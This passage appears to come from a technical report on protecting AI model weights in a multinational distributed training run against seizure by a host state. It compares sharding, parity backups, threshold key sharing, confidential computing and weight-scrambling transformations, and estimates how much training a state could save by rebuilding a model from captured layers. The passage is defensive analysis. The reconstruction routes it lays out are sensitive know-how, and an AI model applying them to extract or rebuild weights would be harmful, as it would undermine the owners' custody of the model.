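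A rough calculation suggests that the state's copy would be further from the average of all the sites' copies than the shared model they started from. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper reports that separate learners change the model in directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so each site's local work adds something that the others lack. If four sites' changes have the same length R and are exactly at right angles, their average has length R/2. The shared starting model is then R/2 from the average of the four copies, while each site's own copy is 0.87R from it. A greater distance does not necessarily mean a worse model, but the state would at least lack the other three sites' work from that round.

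One merge is a very small part of the run, though. In the example run, the seized site lacks at most the last 20 minutes of the other three sites' work, which it could replace with about an hour of its own computing. This gives an excludability ratio of 0.0004. After the final merge, the ratio is 0. The project could withhold the result of the last merge from the sites, but each would still have a copy within an hour's computing of the finished model.

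The state could also use the shared weights from the start of the round instead of the site's drifted copy, if the site's software keeps them. The original DiLoCo has to keep them, because each site calculates the difference between those weights and its own updated copy. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the syncer makes that comparison, so a learner may have only its working copy, with each fragment refreshed at a slightly different time.

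The state can also train the model further without partners. Douillard and colleagues applied their method to a single copy, merging it every 500 steps with its own earlier version. The copy learned faster and finished with a lower perplexity than the same model under ordinary training. A state that seizes the site mid-run would still have to do the remaining training, at a quarter of the original speed.

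### The outer optimizer's state

The only thing a site may lack is the momentum m, which the outer optimizer carries from round to round. At 4 bytes per weight, it would take up 1.6 TB in the example run. Where it is stored depends on the implementation. Douillard and colleagues ran the outer optimizer on a separate server connected to all the groups. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the outer optimizer is part of the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors and is split into as many parts as there are learners. According to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), typical implementations store the momentum on every replica, in which case the state would capture it with everything else.

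A project could keep the outer optimizer in a neutral country, but this would protect very little. With μ = 0.9, a round's contribution to the momentum fades to about a third after ten more rounds, or a little over three hours in the example run. A state that restarted with m = 0 would soon rebuild the momentum. In *Outer-Momentum Restarting in High-Dimensional Two-Phase Optimization*, Topollai, Ma and colleagues (2026) erased the momentum every three rounds while training a model of 150 million weights on two replicas. The best results matched those without resets, and training remained stable under a wider range of settings. The test was small, but a state training alone could also drop the outer optimizer and continue with the inner one.

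### Why sharding inside a site does not help

Each site has to divide its copy among many machines, because the training state alone would fill the memory of 60 accelerators that hold 80 GB each. It can use any of the four methods from the first section, since DiLoCo only governs what happens between sites. The site still holds every piece of the model, although engineers often call the result a "sharded" model, which may sound like a safeguard.

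A government that seizes the building gets every shard of the model, the network that connects them, and the software that records which machine holds what. Sharding would therefore not hinder it as it would a thief who carried off a few servers. The machines already combine their shards at every training step, and the site's ordinary checkpoint software can write them all to disk. The site probably also holds extra copies of the model. If 80 accelerators are enough for one copy and its activations, 10,000 could hold 125 copies, and the state could lose many machines without losing any part of the model.

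Sharding protects the model only when the shards are in different countries. DiLoCo allows this because a copy does not have to fit inside one site. Rahman describes runs in which each copy is split as a pipeline across a chain of sites, and the chains merge their copies as single sites do in DiLoCo. The example run could use this method for the arrangement mentioned in the first section, in which each of two pairs of countries holds one copy.

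This protection requires more bandwidth. Each pair would process half of the text and pass about 0.9 terabits a second in each direction between its two sites, roughly 175 times what a 5-gigabit link can carry. If the hundredfold compression that Avraham and colleagues achieved also worked for a model of this size, the traffic would fall to about 9 gigabits a second. The project could then withhold half of the model from each host using little more bandwidth than it needs when every host has a full copy.

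## How backup copies and encryption decide what is captured

Splitting the model between countries protects it only if the backups are split too. Suppose the example run is a single pipeline, with sites 1 to 4 training model shards A, B, C and D respectively. Each shard and its optimizer state take up 1.2 TB. A state that seizes site 1 should find only A. If site 1 also stores backups of B, C and D in case another site fails, the state gets the whole model.

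### Where checkpoints end up

The partners can't avoid this problem by doing without backups. Meta's training of Llama 3 stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days (Han, Jiang and colleagues, *TierCheck*, 2026). At the same rate per accelerator, the example run would stop about 490 times, or once every hour and a quarter. After each stop, the machines have to reload a checkpoint and repeat the work done since it was saved.

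Each accelerator saves its own piece of the training state, and the pieces together form the checkpoint. During the training of *Cosmos 3* (2026), a family of models for robots and other physical machines, each device wrote its piece to object storage, a network service for large files. This practice alone gives a host nothing new, because the pieces written at site 1 only add up to A. Whether the host obtains more depends on where the files go afterwards.

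Most systems save checkpoints in the background. The accelerators copy their state into the memory of the servers that house them, training resumes, and a separate process moves the copy to storage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which only a short preparation phase interrupts training. A site can therefore hold three versions of this state: the current one in the accelerators, a recent one in server memory and an older one on disk. *BitSnap* (2025) keeps several past versions in server memory in case the latest is damaged. If it saves every 20 steps, the copies from steps 60 and 80 are still there at step 100. The Beam system can also export other data, including activations, along the same path, so a site's disks may hold more than checkpoints.

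Some systems place extra copies in other machines' memory, which is much faster to read than remote storage. Han and colleagues' research prototype sends frequent small updates to a second machine in the same rack and complete checkpoints to remote storage. It deletes the copies in memory only once the remote copy is safe. The second machine is at the same site, so the host gains nothing from it. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a production system in which each device backs up its piece on a machine outside the groups it trains with, because the system sometimes removes a whole group at once after a fault. This rule is sensible in one company's data centre, but if the machines were in four countries, it could send part of A abroad, so a project would have to restrict backups to machines in the same country.

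Copies in memory disappear when the power fails, so the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) concludes that a run also needs persistent storage. That storage can be at the site, elsewhere in the host country, in a partner country or with a commercial cloud company.

Developers also keep old versions to study how a model changes and to go back when training becomes unstable, as *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) explains. The system in *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) moves files past a certain age to cheaper hard disks and keeps them available under the same path. If the example run saved every 30 minutes and deleted nothing, site 1 would end up with about 1,250 versions of A, or 1,500 TB. A state that already has the latest A would gain little from these, and much more from a single old copy of B left behind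 after a test or a transfer.

### Who holds the checkpoints in Agora

Pluralis had the full weights of the model it trained over the internet with its Agora system. Its own machines saved every stage of the model to cloud object storage every 500 steps, or about every eight hours, and new contributors downloaded their stage from there. Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights", but this is true only of the outside contributors.

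Pluralis also held all seven stages on its own machines. It alone ran the first and last stages, and it kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. It ran the whole model without contributors for the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps.

This was practical because contributors came and went constantly and someone had to keep the run going. A multinational project would face similar pressure to appoint a reliable operator with a central checkpoint store. A government with legal power over that operator, or the country where the store is located, could obtain the complete model without seizing any of the four training sites.

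### Copying shards between sites

*All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) compares three ways to survive the loss of a whole stage. One is a central store, as in Agora. Another, used in the earlier system Bamboo, makes each machine keep a copy of the next stage as well as its own. In the example run, site 1 would hold shards A and B, site 2 would hold B and C, site 3 would hold C and D, and site 4 would hold D and A. The partners could rebuild any one lost site, but a state that seized one would have half the model. Two states that seized sites 1 and 3 could combine their shards to get the whole model.

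Blagoev and colleagues' own method keeps no copies of the main layers. It replaces a lost stage with a weighted average of the stages on either side and continues training. In tests on models of up to 1.5 billion weights, training reached its target up to 12% sooner with this method than with redundant copies. The basic version can't replace the first or last stage, which are half of the stages in the example run, and no version can replace two consecutive stages. The method leaves nothing extra for a state to seize, but any technique that lets the partners rebuild missing layers from neighbouring ones might also help the state rebuild them.

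### Parity instead of copies

Storage engineers can protect data with parity, which needs less extra storage than full copies. *ECRM* (2021) describes the simplest case, in which a system adds up the contents of three disks and stores the sum on a fourth. If any one disk fails, its contents can be recalculated from the other three. Full copies would take three extra disks instead of one. For computer files, the usual operation is XOR, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Applying the same file twice cancels it out, so (A XOR C) XOR C = A.

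Suppose that site 2 also stores A XOR C, and site 3 also stores B XOR D:

| Site | Trains | Also stores | If the site is lost, the partners calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Nothing | A, from A XOR C at site 2 and C at site 3 |
| 2 | B | A XOR C | B, from B XOR D at site 3 and D at site 4 |
| 3 | C | B XOR D | C, from A XOR C at site 2 and A at site 1 |
| 4 | D | Nothing | D, from B XOR D at site 3 and B at site 2 |

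The partners can rebuild any one lost site, but no site holds another site's shard outright. Site 2 holds B, which does not help it separate A from C.

The choice of shards to combine in a parity file matters. If site 1 stored A XOR B alongside its own shard A, a state that seized the site could recover B. The parity file would also be useless for rebuilding A, because both would be lost with the site.

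The scheme is weak against two states acting together. Site 2 can use C from site 3 to recover A, and site 3 can use B from site 2 to recover D, so together they have the whole model. The partners could fix this by spreading the parity more evenly. *Fault-Tolerant Hybrid-Parallel Training at Scale with Reliable and Efficient In-memory Checkpointing* (2023) does this with four machines in one cluster, where each machine stores the parity of pieces from the other three. In the example run, the partners would split each shard into three pieces, and each site would store the XOR of one piece from each of the other three sites. Any three sites could then rebuild the fourth site's shard, but two sites together would have only their own two shards and some mixtures of pieces from the other two.

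| Backup policy | What one seized site holds | What the worst pair of sites holds | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies abroad | A quarter | Half | None |
| Central store | A quarter (the store has everything) | Half | 4.8 TB |
| Every site stores everything | Everything | Everything | 14.4 TB |
| Each site stores the next shard | Half | Everything | 4.8 TB |
| A XOR C at site 2, B XOR D at site 3 | A quarter, and at sites 2 and 3 a parity file | Everything | 2.4 TB |
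| Parity spread over all four sites | A quarter and a parity file | Half and two parity files | 1.6 TB |

Using a backup also weakens the protection. If the partners lose site 1 and want to continue, the three remaining sites have to hold all four shards. Even if they divide the layers evenly, each host then has a third of the model instead of a quarter.

XOR is not proper encryption either, because it hides A completely only when the other file is random and never reused, and model weights are far from random. A computer stores each weight as a sign, an approximate size and a more precise fraction. Most weights in a trained model are small numbers of similar size, so anyone holding A XOR C could tell which pairs of weights have the same sign and roughly how their sizes compare. An old copy of C would let them learn much more. Most signs and approximate sizes change little between nearby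 versions, so XORing the old copy with the parity file would expose them for much of A.

The partners could avoid this by combining A with a file of random bits, R. Site 2 would store A XOR R and site 3 would store R, so each file alone would be random noise. This takes two extra files for every shard. It is simpler to encrypt the backup with a short key and protect the key.

### Who holds the keys

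If the partners encrypt every backup properly, it hardly matters where they store it. Each of the four sites could keep all four encrypted shards, and a seized site would still have only its own in readable form. What the host state obtains then depends on who can decrypt the backups.

Ordinary disk encryption gives weak protection against seizure, because a running server keeps the key in memory. It protects disks that are powered off, but not a site that is still running or whose operator obeys the government.

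A site can also write backups that it can't read. In public-key encryption, one key encrypts and a different one decrypts. Site 1 could have only the encrypting key, while the partners kept the decrypting key abroad. After a seizure, they could refuse to use it, leaving the state with unreadable files.

The partners might not trust any one government with the decrypting key. In a threshold scheme, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, several holders each have a share of the key, and only a large enough group can reconstruct it. Under Forethought's plan, six of nine founding members would have to agree. To share a key K on those terms, the project would choose five random numbers and form

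f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

with all calculations modulo a large prime number. The nine members would receive f(1) to f(9). Six values determine the whole curve, and therefore K, which is f(0). Five values are consistent with every possible K, so five members together learn nothing about it. The United States would have half of the machines but only one of the nine shares.

Long and colleagues list Shamir's method among the cryptographic solutions they consider too expensive at scale. Computing on secretly shared weights throughout training does require a great deal of computation, but splitting a 32-byte key into shares requires almost none.

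Delay is a more serious problem. Six governments could not realistically approve 490 restarts in 26 days. An automatic key service abroad could approve them, but it would have to detect a seizure quickly, and it could release keys to a government that had infiltrated the site beforehand. A better arrangement could build on the tiered design that Han and colleagues propose. Each site could keep readable copies of its own shard for routine restarts, which would give its host nothing that isn't already in the accelerators. The project would need the threshold key only if a whole site were lost.

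Encrypting stored files can't stop a host from capturing the site's own shard, because the accelerators need those weights in usable form to train them. A threshold key also controls only decryption. Once six members agree to run the finished model in one country, machines there hold the whole model, and that country's government can take it without another vote.

### Protected execution

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by protecting the weights while the machines use them. The processor and accelerator form a protected area that excludes the building's operator and the operator's management software. Before a partner sends a decryption key, the hardware can prove cryptographically which software it is running.

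*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators offer this protection. They encrypt data on its way between the processor and the accelerator, and between accelerators in the same protected group. They don't encrypt the accelerator's own memory, because encrypting every access would slow the calculations too much. Instead, they only control which programs may read it. Someone with physical access to the hardware may therefore be able to recover readable weights.

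Protected execution should work against a remote intruder, another customer in the same building or an official with only an administrator's password. It also helps against an operator that the host government compels to cooperate, as long as the approved software has no function for exporting weights. It is much less reliable against a government that owns the building and has skilled engineers, a laboratory and plenty of time. The protection must cover every machine involved, because one unprotected server can expose the weights it handles.

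Site 1 holds about 500 working copies of A, at 20 accelerators per copy. The state needs to succeed with only one, so it can fail many times if the machines keep running.

*CloakLM* adds a software defence that scatters the weights around the accelerator's memory, so that a raw copy is hard to interpret. Jain and colleagues say it is meant to make attacks harder, not to guarantee secrecy. They designed it for running finished models, not for training, and it doesn't protect against someone who controls the host's operating system.

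If each site has only a quarter of the model, protected execution can at best keep that quarter from the host. It matters much more when every site trains a full copy, because then nothing else keeps the host from obtaining the finished model.

### Shards collected at different times

A state could obtain the four shards at different times. It could copy B through a spy in one month, find an old backup of C in another, and obtain D from an allied government later. Whether these shards work together depends on how much the model changed in between.

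Late in training, a model's weights change slowly. Avraham and colleagues note that the weights are nearly identical from one step to the next, and Agora let contributors start from old copies and catch up over several hundred steps. Long and colleagues expect shards from early in training to go out of date quickly, but shards of a finished model never do. Long and colleagues also put the excludability ratio at essentially zero for someone who collects every stage over time, if no countermeasure is used.

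They were thinking of contributors who leave and rejoin under new names until they have held every stage. Agora's records suggest this is realistic. Of the 208 clients admitted, 106 rejoined. The admission service assigned newcomers to whichever stage was short of machines, so a returning client could have received a different stage.

Long and colleagues' answer is a method called Unextractable Protocol Models, which keeps changing the weights so that shards from different times no longer fit together. Take the boundary between sites 1 and 2. Let V be the last table of weights at site 1 and U the first at site 2, so that an input X becomes XVU. Site 1 generates a random invertible table T and sends it to site 2. The sites then make two changes:

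V becomes VT

U becomes T⁻¹U

The result is unchanged because XVT × T⁻¹U = XVU. Both sites then delete T and regularly repeat the process with a new T.

The idea also works with single numbers. If V is 2 and U is 5, their product is 10. If T is 4, multiplying V by T gives 8 and dividing U by T gives 1.25, so the product is still 10. A state that combines the old V with the new U gets 2.5 instead. In the example run, T would contain 16,384 × 16,384 random numbers, far too many to guess.

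A real model needs further changes. Each layer adds its output to a list of numbers that bypasses the layer, so that list needs the same transformation. Long and colleagues insert extra tables to do this and adapt the steps that rescale the numbers between layers. They mainly use random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the list, treated as a vector, without changing its length, because other kinds of matrix let rounding errors build up much faster. After 10,000 transformations, two small models performed almost exactly as before.

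The method also barely affected training. Long and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, applying a new transformation every 100 steps. The final losses were within 0.01 of those from ordinary training, and training took 1.6% longer. At the step length assumed for DiLoCo, the example run would apply a new transformation every four minutes.

### How well the transformations protect the model

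To test the protection, Long and colleagues took Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about 1 billion weights, and combined layers from different times. They did this with both Meta's released weights and a version they had trained themselves. The combined models had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. They then retrained the combined models and compared how much training this took with training from scratch.

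Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the compute of training from scratch, and reaching 17 took roughly 80%. Even combinations that looked useless therefore kept some of the value of the original training, though less for the lower perplexity target. In the example run, 60% and 80% would mean 62 and 83 days of work on one site, instead of 104 days from scratch.

This is less than Pluralis originally hoped for. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) defined a protected model as one that nobody could extract using less compute than training it from scratch would take.

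The 60% figure probably overstates the protection in the example run. The published experiment treated every layer as a separate stage, so its models had many mismatched boundaries. The example run has only three boundaries between countries, and the 30 layers inside each shard still fit together. The state would need to learn three missing tables with about 0.8 billion numbers in total, equal to 0.2% of the model's weight count. Nobody has published a test of that case at this scale, but learning three tables should be much easier than repairing every layer. A project could add transformations inside each site, but these would not help if the state captured that site's whole shard at one moment.

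The state may also have a shortcut. If it had the activations for the same text from both times, it could calculate the missing table directly, and the ratio would fall almost to zero. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the same text is very unlikely to pass through twice, and because other machines running the same stage can detect false data. In the example run, however, all the machines running a given stage belong to one site, so the other countries would have no independent copy to compare.

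*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that defeats several published methods for hiding weights on users' devices. Those methods mostly reorder, rescale or lightly mask the weights, and the attack starts from a public model that resembles the hidden one. The attack may not work against Long and colleagues' denser transformations, but it is a reason to treat the 60% as provisional.

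Long and colleagues simulated everything on single machines, with models far smaller than a frontier system. Their method also doesn't work with Adam, the optimizer that most large runs use, so they used Muon instead. Adam stores averages of squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs that the transformation needs. Agora's main run used a version of Adam, so it apparently went without this protection.

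Finally, the transformations do not protect shards saved at the same step, because those shards always fit together. If site 1 stores a backup of B from the same step as its own copy of A, the two halves of the boundary match. The partners need this property to restart the run from a checkpoint, but it also makes a complete set of old checkpoints, in a central store or on one site's disks, a working model for anyone who can read it.

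## Rebuilding missing layers when only some are held

If the partners keep the decryption keys abroad, a state that seizes site 1 finds only shard A, which contains layers 1 to 30 of the example run's 120. If the state also has no access to the finished model and no recording of the activations that passed between the sites, it has to make the other 90 layers itself or settle for a shallower model.

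Either way, the captured layers are valuable only for the training they save. Researchers have tested how to repair a small gap in an otherwise complete model, and how to build a shallow model from selected layers of a deep one. The state's problem is harder than both, so most of the available figures are only limits or analogies for its case.

### Why layers are partly replaceable

Each layer takes a list of numbers x and adds a correction f(x), so the next layer receives x + f(x). A residual connection carries x around the layer unchanged. If someone deletes the layer, the next one still receives x, which lacks only one of many corrections.

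Residual connections also give the layers a common internal code, because every layer reads from and writes to the same list of numbers. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, where they feed a block's output back into the same block so that a few layers do the computation of many.

An early experiment suggested that single layers hardly matter. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) describes randomizing the weights of each of the 12 layers of BERT, an older Google language model, one layer at a time, and then briefly training the model on a specific task. This had little effect on the results, except for the first layer on one of three tasks. The intact neighbouring layers may have made the new layer easier to train by constraining what it could learn.

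Later work found that layers differ greatly in importance. In 2024 Gromov and colleagues removed the layers that changed their input least, and concluded that reasoning needs more layers than recalling facts. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, showed that a small change to the input is a poor sign that a layer can be removed safely. Layer 16 of the open model OLMo barely alters its input, but removing it reduced the model's accuracy by 66% on average over ten datasets, because later layers amplify this small change. A layer's importance also depends on the task: removing layer 14 reduced accuracy by about 41% on a set of maths problems and about 1% on a set of programming tasks.

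The state is missing three quarters of the layers. *Ghosted Layers* (2026) explains that the first surviving layer after a gap receives lists of numbers unlike those it received in training, and the error spreads through every layer after it. The paper's remedy is a simple linear correction fitted to the intact model's activations, which the state doesn't have.

### Starting points for the missing layers

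The simplest option is to fill the 90 missing layers with random numbers and train. The state could also stack four copies of its 30 layers to make 120. The copies would at least represent information in the same way, and training would then let them take on different roles.

Developers already use copying to save computing when they train new models. They train a shallow model first, duplicate its layers, and continue with the deeper one. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a model with 209 billion weights, gives a formula for the loss L reached with a given amount of compute C:

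L = 2.426 × C^(−0.0597) for a model trained at full depth from the start

L = 2.394 × C^(−0.0597) for a model that grows once by copying

Loss falls very slowly with compute, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a much larger percentage difference in compute. To reach the same loss, the growing model needs (2.394 / 2.426)^(1/0.0597) = 0.80 times as much compute, a saving of 20%. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) estimates savings of 22% for models of 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, and 26% at 3 billion. Those estimates compare the compute needed to train on the same amount of text, and the growing model needs less because it is shallower for part of the run.

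A state with no seized layers could also train a 30-layer model and grow it, so an excludability ratio of 0.8 would not show that the captured layers had helped. If the partners had grown their own model in the same way, the original cost would already reflect the saving, and the state's baseline ratio would again be 1.

The missing layers could also come from a public model. Llama 3 405B has the same width as the example model, so its layers would fit, but they would probably not work because separately trained models represent information differently. Even closely related models can be incompatible. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) copied the early layers of one model into another version trained with a different objective. The combination did worse than either original because the later layers had adapted to different early ones. The combined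 model was not retrained, so this result doesn't rule out transplanted layers as a starting point for further training. But a state with a public model of similar quality would probably do better to build on that whole model and ignore the seized layers.

The state could also train a shallower model and use it as it is. A 30-layer version of the example model would have 100 billion weights and need a quarter as much compute per token. One site could train it on all 15 trillion tokens in 26 days, even without starting from the captured layers. It would be weaker than the 120-layer model, so it doesn't count as equivalent in the excludability ratio, but a state might still find it useful.

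### Averaging the neighbours of a missing stage

The most successful repair without a backup works on a much smaller gap. Blagoev and colleagues developed CheckFree, the method mentioned earlier for rebuilding a failed stage from the stages on either side. For a lost stage i, the new weights are

Wᵢ = (a × Wᵢ₋₁ + b × Wᵢ₊₁) / (a + b)

where a and b are the squared sizes of the two neighbours' most recent gradients. If a is 3 and b is 1, corresponding weights of 2 and 6 give a new weight of 3. A large gradient suggests that a stage still has much to learn, so the formula gives that stage more influence, and the new stage can take over some of its work. Training then continues with slightly larger steps for the new stage.

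Blagoev and colleagues compared this with simpler choices in a model of 500 million weights whose middle stages failed repeatedly. Filling the lost stage with random weights did worst. Copying the previous stage did much better, and averaging the two neighbours did better still, particularly with the gradient weighting. They also tested models of 124 million and 1.5 billion weights. After 30,000 steps, the largest model had a perplexity of 17.59 on web text, compared with 16.07 for a run without failures.

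Their training times allow a rough estimate of how much extra training one lost stage requires. The 500-million-weight model reached its target loss in 10,000 steps without failures. With a 5% chance of failure every hour, it took 14,500 steps over 368 hours. That rate implies at least 18 failures, so each failure added at most about 250 steps on average, or 2.5% of an undisturbed run. This is an average, and a stage lost near the end may require more extra steps than one lost early.

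A single state can't use this method because, whichever site it holds, no missing stage has a surviving neighbour on both sides. If it holds site 1 or site 4, it lacks three stages in a row. If it holds site 2, it lacks the first stage and the last two, and if it holds site 3, it lacks the first two stages and the last.

Three states acting together that held sites 1, 2 and 4 would lack only shard C, and would have the shards on either side of it, B and D. If the repair took 2.5% as much training as the original run, they could finish it on their three sites in less than a day. This estimate assumes that a result for one sixth of a small model's layers carries over to a quarter of a large model's layers, but even if the repair took ten times as much training, they would have a working model in nine days. A pipeline therefore gives much less protection against three cooperating hosts than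 one might expect from the missing quarter of the weights.

The partners could also weaken the protection themselves by preparing the run for CheckFree+, an extended version of CheckFree that can replace the first and last stages. On half of the batches, the machines swap the order of the first two stages and of the last two, so each stage in a pair partly learns the other's role and the two end up with similar weights. In the example run, a state that seized site 2 would then hold a rough substitute for shard A as well as shard B. CheckFree+ also has neighbouring stages store the embedding table, which converts tokens into lists of numbers, and the output table, which converts the final lists into predictions. A project that cared about custody would have to do without this preparation.

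### How well retraining repairs larger losses

When a model loses many layers, modest retraining restores its accuracy on multiple-choice questions much better than its reasoning. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed 25% of the layers from several open models. A Llama model retrained on answers from its intact version kept nearly 90% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that required a written solution.

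They then tried an easier test, retraining all the remaining weights on text that matched it: the intact models' solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Removing layers had cut Llama's score from 79.3% to 0.9%, and retraining raised it to 51.5%. Qwen fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Mistral, which had originally scored 46.1%, reached only 11.3%.

The damage extended to very simple arithmetic. On problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, the average accuracy of three models fell from 72.5% to 29%, and general retraining raised it to 51.1%. The models only had to produce a single digit, so losing track of long solutions doesn't fully explain the drop.

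Shrestha and colleagues also examined Minitron, a public model that Nvidia made by removing half of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B and training the rest to imitate the original on about 94 billion tokens. After Shrestha and colleagues trained it further, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half of the original model's score, and about a third of the original's score on a set of programming tasks. Nvidia's team reported better results after several more rounds of training on maths, code and instructions.

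These experiments were easier than the state's task in several respects. The researchers kept 75% or 50% of the layers, while the state has 25%. They could also choose which layers to remove, and could use the intact model to generate training answers or as a teacher. On this evidence, a state with one block of 30 layers and a small training budget should expect a very poor model.

But a state has far more computing power than these researchers used. Shrestha and colleagues designed their main experiments for a single accelerator. Even Minitron's 94 billion tokens of training, including the teacher's calculations, would take one example site only about 17 minutes. The researchers also left their models shallow, whereas the state could add new layers to restore the full depth. They explicitly avoid concluding that recovery is impossible. Their results show that a short repair isn't enough,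 but not how much of a full training run the state could save.

### What part of a model is worth as a head start

The best test of that question compares a model built from surviving layers with one of the same architecture that starts from random weights. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-layer, 8-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens. They removed half of its layers, trained the remaining 16 on another 50 billion tokens, and compared the result with randomly initialised 16-layer models.

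| Starting point for the 16-layer model | Tokens in this training | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 50 billion | 10.77 | 60.7% |
| 16 layers from the trained model | 50 billion | 9.41 | 64.4% |
| Random weights | 250 billion | 9.01 | 66.2% |

If each doubling of the training text brings the same improvement, the randomly initialized model would need 150 to 170 billion tokens to match the one with inherited layers. Inheriting layers would then cut the training needed to about 0.3 of the normal amount. This interpolation is rough, and the target model was shallower and weaker than the original.

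The advantage shrank when Xu and colleagues kept only 8, 4 or 2 of the 32 layers. With 8 layers, the same fraction that the state has, the inherited model's lead was much narrower than with 16, and with 2 it had practically disappeared. They removed the layers whose loss did the least damage, but a state can't choose which layers it loses.

The advantage also shrank with longer training. The model that inherited half of the layers still led after 500 billion tokens of retraining, but by less than at first. This matters for a state that wants to match the finished model, because it would have to train for a long time. The stitching experiment by Long and colleagues showed a similar pattern, with its 60% ratio rising to about 80% for a more demanding target.

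McLeish and colleagues' result for looped models can support either a hopeful or a pessimistic view. They took 8 of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, arranged them so that the middle four could repeat many times, and trained the result without a teacher model. After 120 billion tokens, it scored 55.6% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. A model of the same design that started from random weights scored 48.3%. McLeish and colleagues extended the two loss curves and estimated that the random model would catch up after about 950 billion tokens, and probably later.

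A lead that lasts for 950 billion tokens covers only about a tenth of the 9 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B. If the curves really met that early, inherited layers would save nothing in a run as long as the original. The saving in a full run depends on whether inherited layers save a fixed number of tokens or a fixed share of the run. A fixed saving of 500 billion tokens would be only 3% of a 15-trillion-token run. If the share is constant, the ratio from a short experiment may still apply to the full run. The narrowing lead in both sets of experiments suggests that the true value is somewhere between these, but nobody has run the test long enough to find out.

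### Keeping the captured layers fixed

A sensible procedure would be to freeze the 30 captured layers at first, train only the 90 new ones, and later train them all together. The new layers would start with random weights, so their first gradients would be nearly meaningless and could damage the captured layers if those were trained too.

Freezing a layer saves a little computing at every step. Training takes six operations per weight per token, and a frozen layer can skip the two that compute its weight gradients. If no layer below it needs training, it can also skip the two that pass the gradient down.

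For layers 1 to 30, frozen together with the embedding table, both parts of the backward pass disappear. The cost of a step falls to

3/4 + (1/4 × 2/6) = 0.83 of the original.

Layers from any other site have untrained layers below them, so the signal still has to pass through them. Their cost is

3/4 + (1/4 × 4/6) = 0.92 of the original.

These figures assume that the new layers need as many training tokens as the original run used. The saving can be larger only if they need fewer.

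There is some evidence that holding some layers reduces the data needed to rebuild the rest. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) kept the known early layers of small image-recognition networks and trained the rest from random weights. The more layers they knew, the fewer labelled images they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original accuracy. Language models would probably show a reduction too, but its size may differ, because the largest network tested had about 11 million weights and the early layers of image networks detect edges and textures that are useful in almost any such network.

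*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* reports a test of freezing layers in a language model, although all of the model's layers had already been trained. Freezing the early layers during one phase of further training lowered the final score from 61.6% to 59.3%, while freezing the middle ones left it at 61.2%. That is a reason not to keep layers 1 to 30 frozen throughout. No one seems to have published an experiment that froze a quarter of a large language model and trained the rest from random weights.

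### How much depends on which site it is

Early layers appear to be a better starting point for a new model than late ones. In *When Attention Collapses*, Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model and used three blocks of its layers to initialize new four-layer models. Layers 1 to 4 and layers 5 to 8 both helped, and layers 5 to 8 gave the lowest final loss. Layers 9 to 12 were hardly better than random weights.

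Sanyal and colleagues trace this to attention, the part of a layer that mixes in information from other tokens. In many of the later layers, attention barely distinguished between tokens, so those layers contained little that a new model could use. They found the same pattern in larger models, including Llama 3 8B, but tested the late layers as a starting point only in GPT-2 models of up to 770 million weights.

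The full method uses the early layers and the embedding and output tables. Models of 16 to 24 layers that inherited these from originals of 24 to 48 layers reached the same loss as randomly initialized models in about half as many steps. For the two larger models, which needed only one round of training, this gives a ratio of about 0.5. The smallest needed three rounds, so it saved less overall, or nothing.

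The last layers can still be essential to a working model. Hinostroza and colleagues left the first two and last two layers out of their comparison because their importance was obvious. A late layer may do a job that the finished model needs but that a new layer can quickly be trained to do, which is the worst combination for a state that has only late layers.

| Site | What the state holds | Cost per step with these layers frozen | Nearest evidence for their value as a start |
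|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layers 1 to 30 and the embedding table | 0.83 | The first third of GPT-2 helped |
| 2 | Layers 31 to 60 | 0.92 | The first and middle thirds of GPT-2 helped |
| 3 | Layers 61 to 90 | 0.92 | Mostly in the middle third, which helped |
| 4 | Layers 91 to 120 and the output table | 0.92 | The last third of GPT-2 was hardly better than random |

Sites 2 and 3 may be worth less than this comparison suggests, because they have neither table. A state at site 2 wouldn't know what kind of list layer 31 normally receives. It would have to train new lower layers to produce suitable lists, guided only by the errors at the end of the model, before the layers it seized became useful. A state at site 1 can run real text through its 30 layers from the first day and see exactly what layer 31 should receive.

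A project that particularly distrusted one host could use this by assigning that host the last stage, which also completes the predictions. The evidence is too limited to rely on this as a safeguard, but the arrangement would cost almost nothing because every stage needs about the same machines.

### What the ratios mean in days

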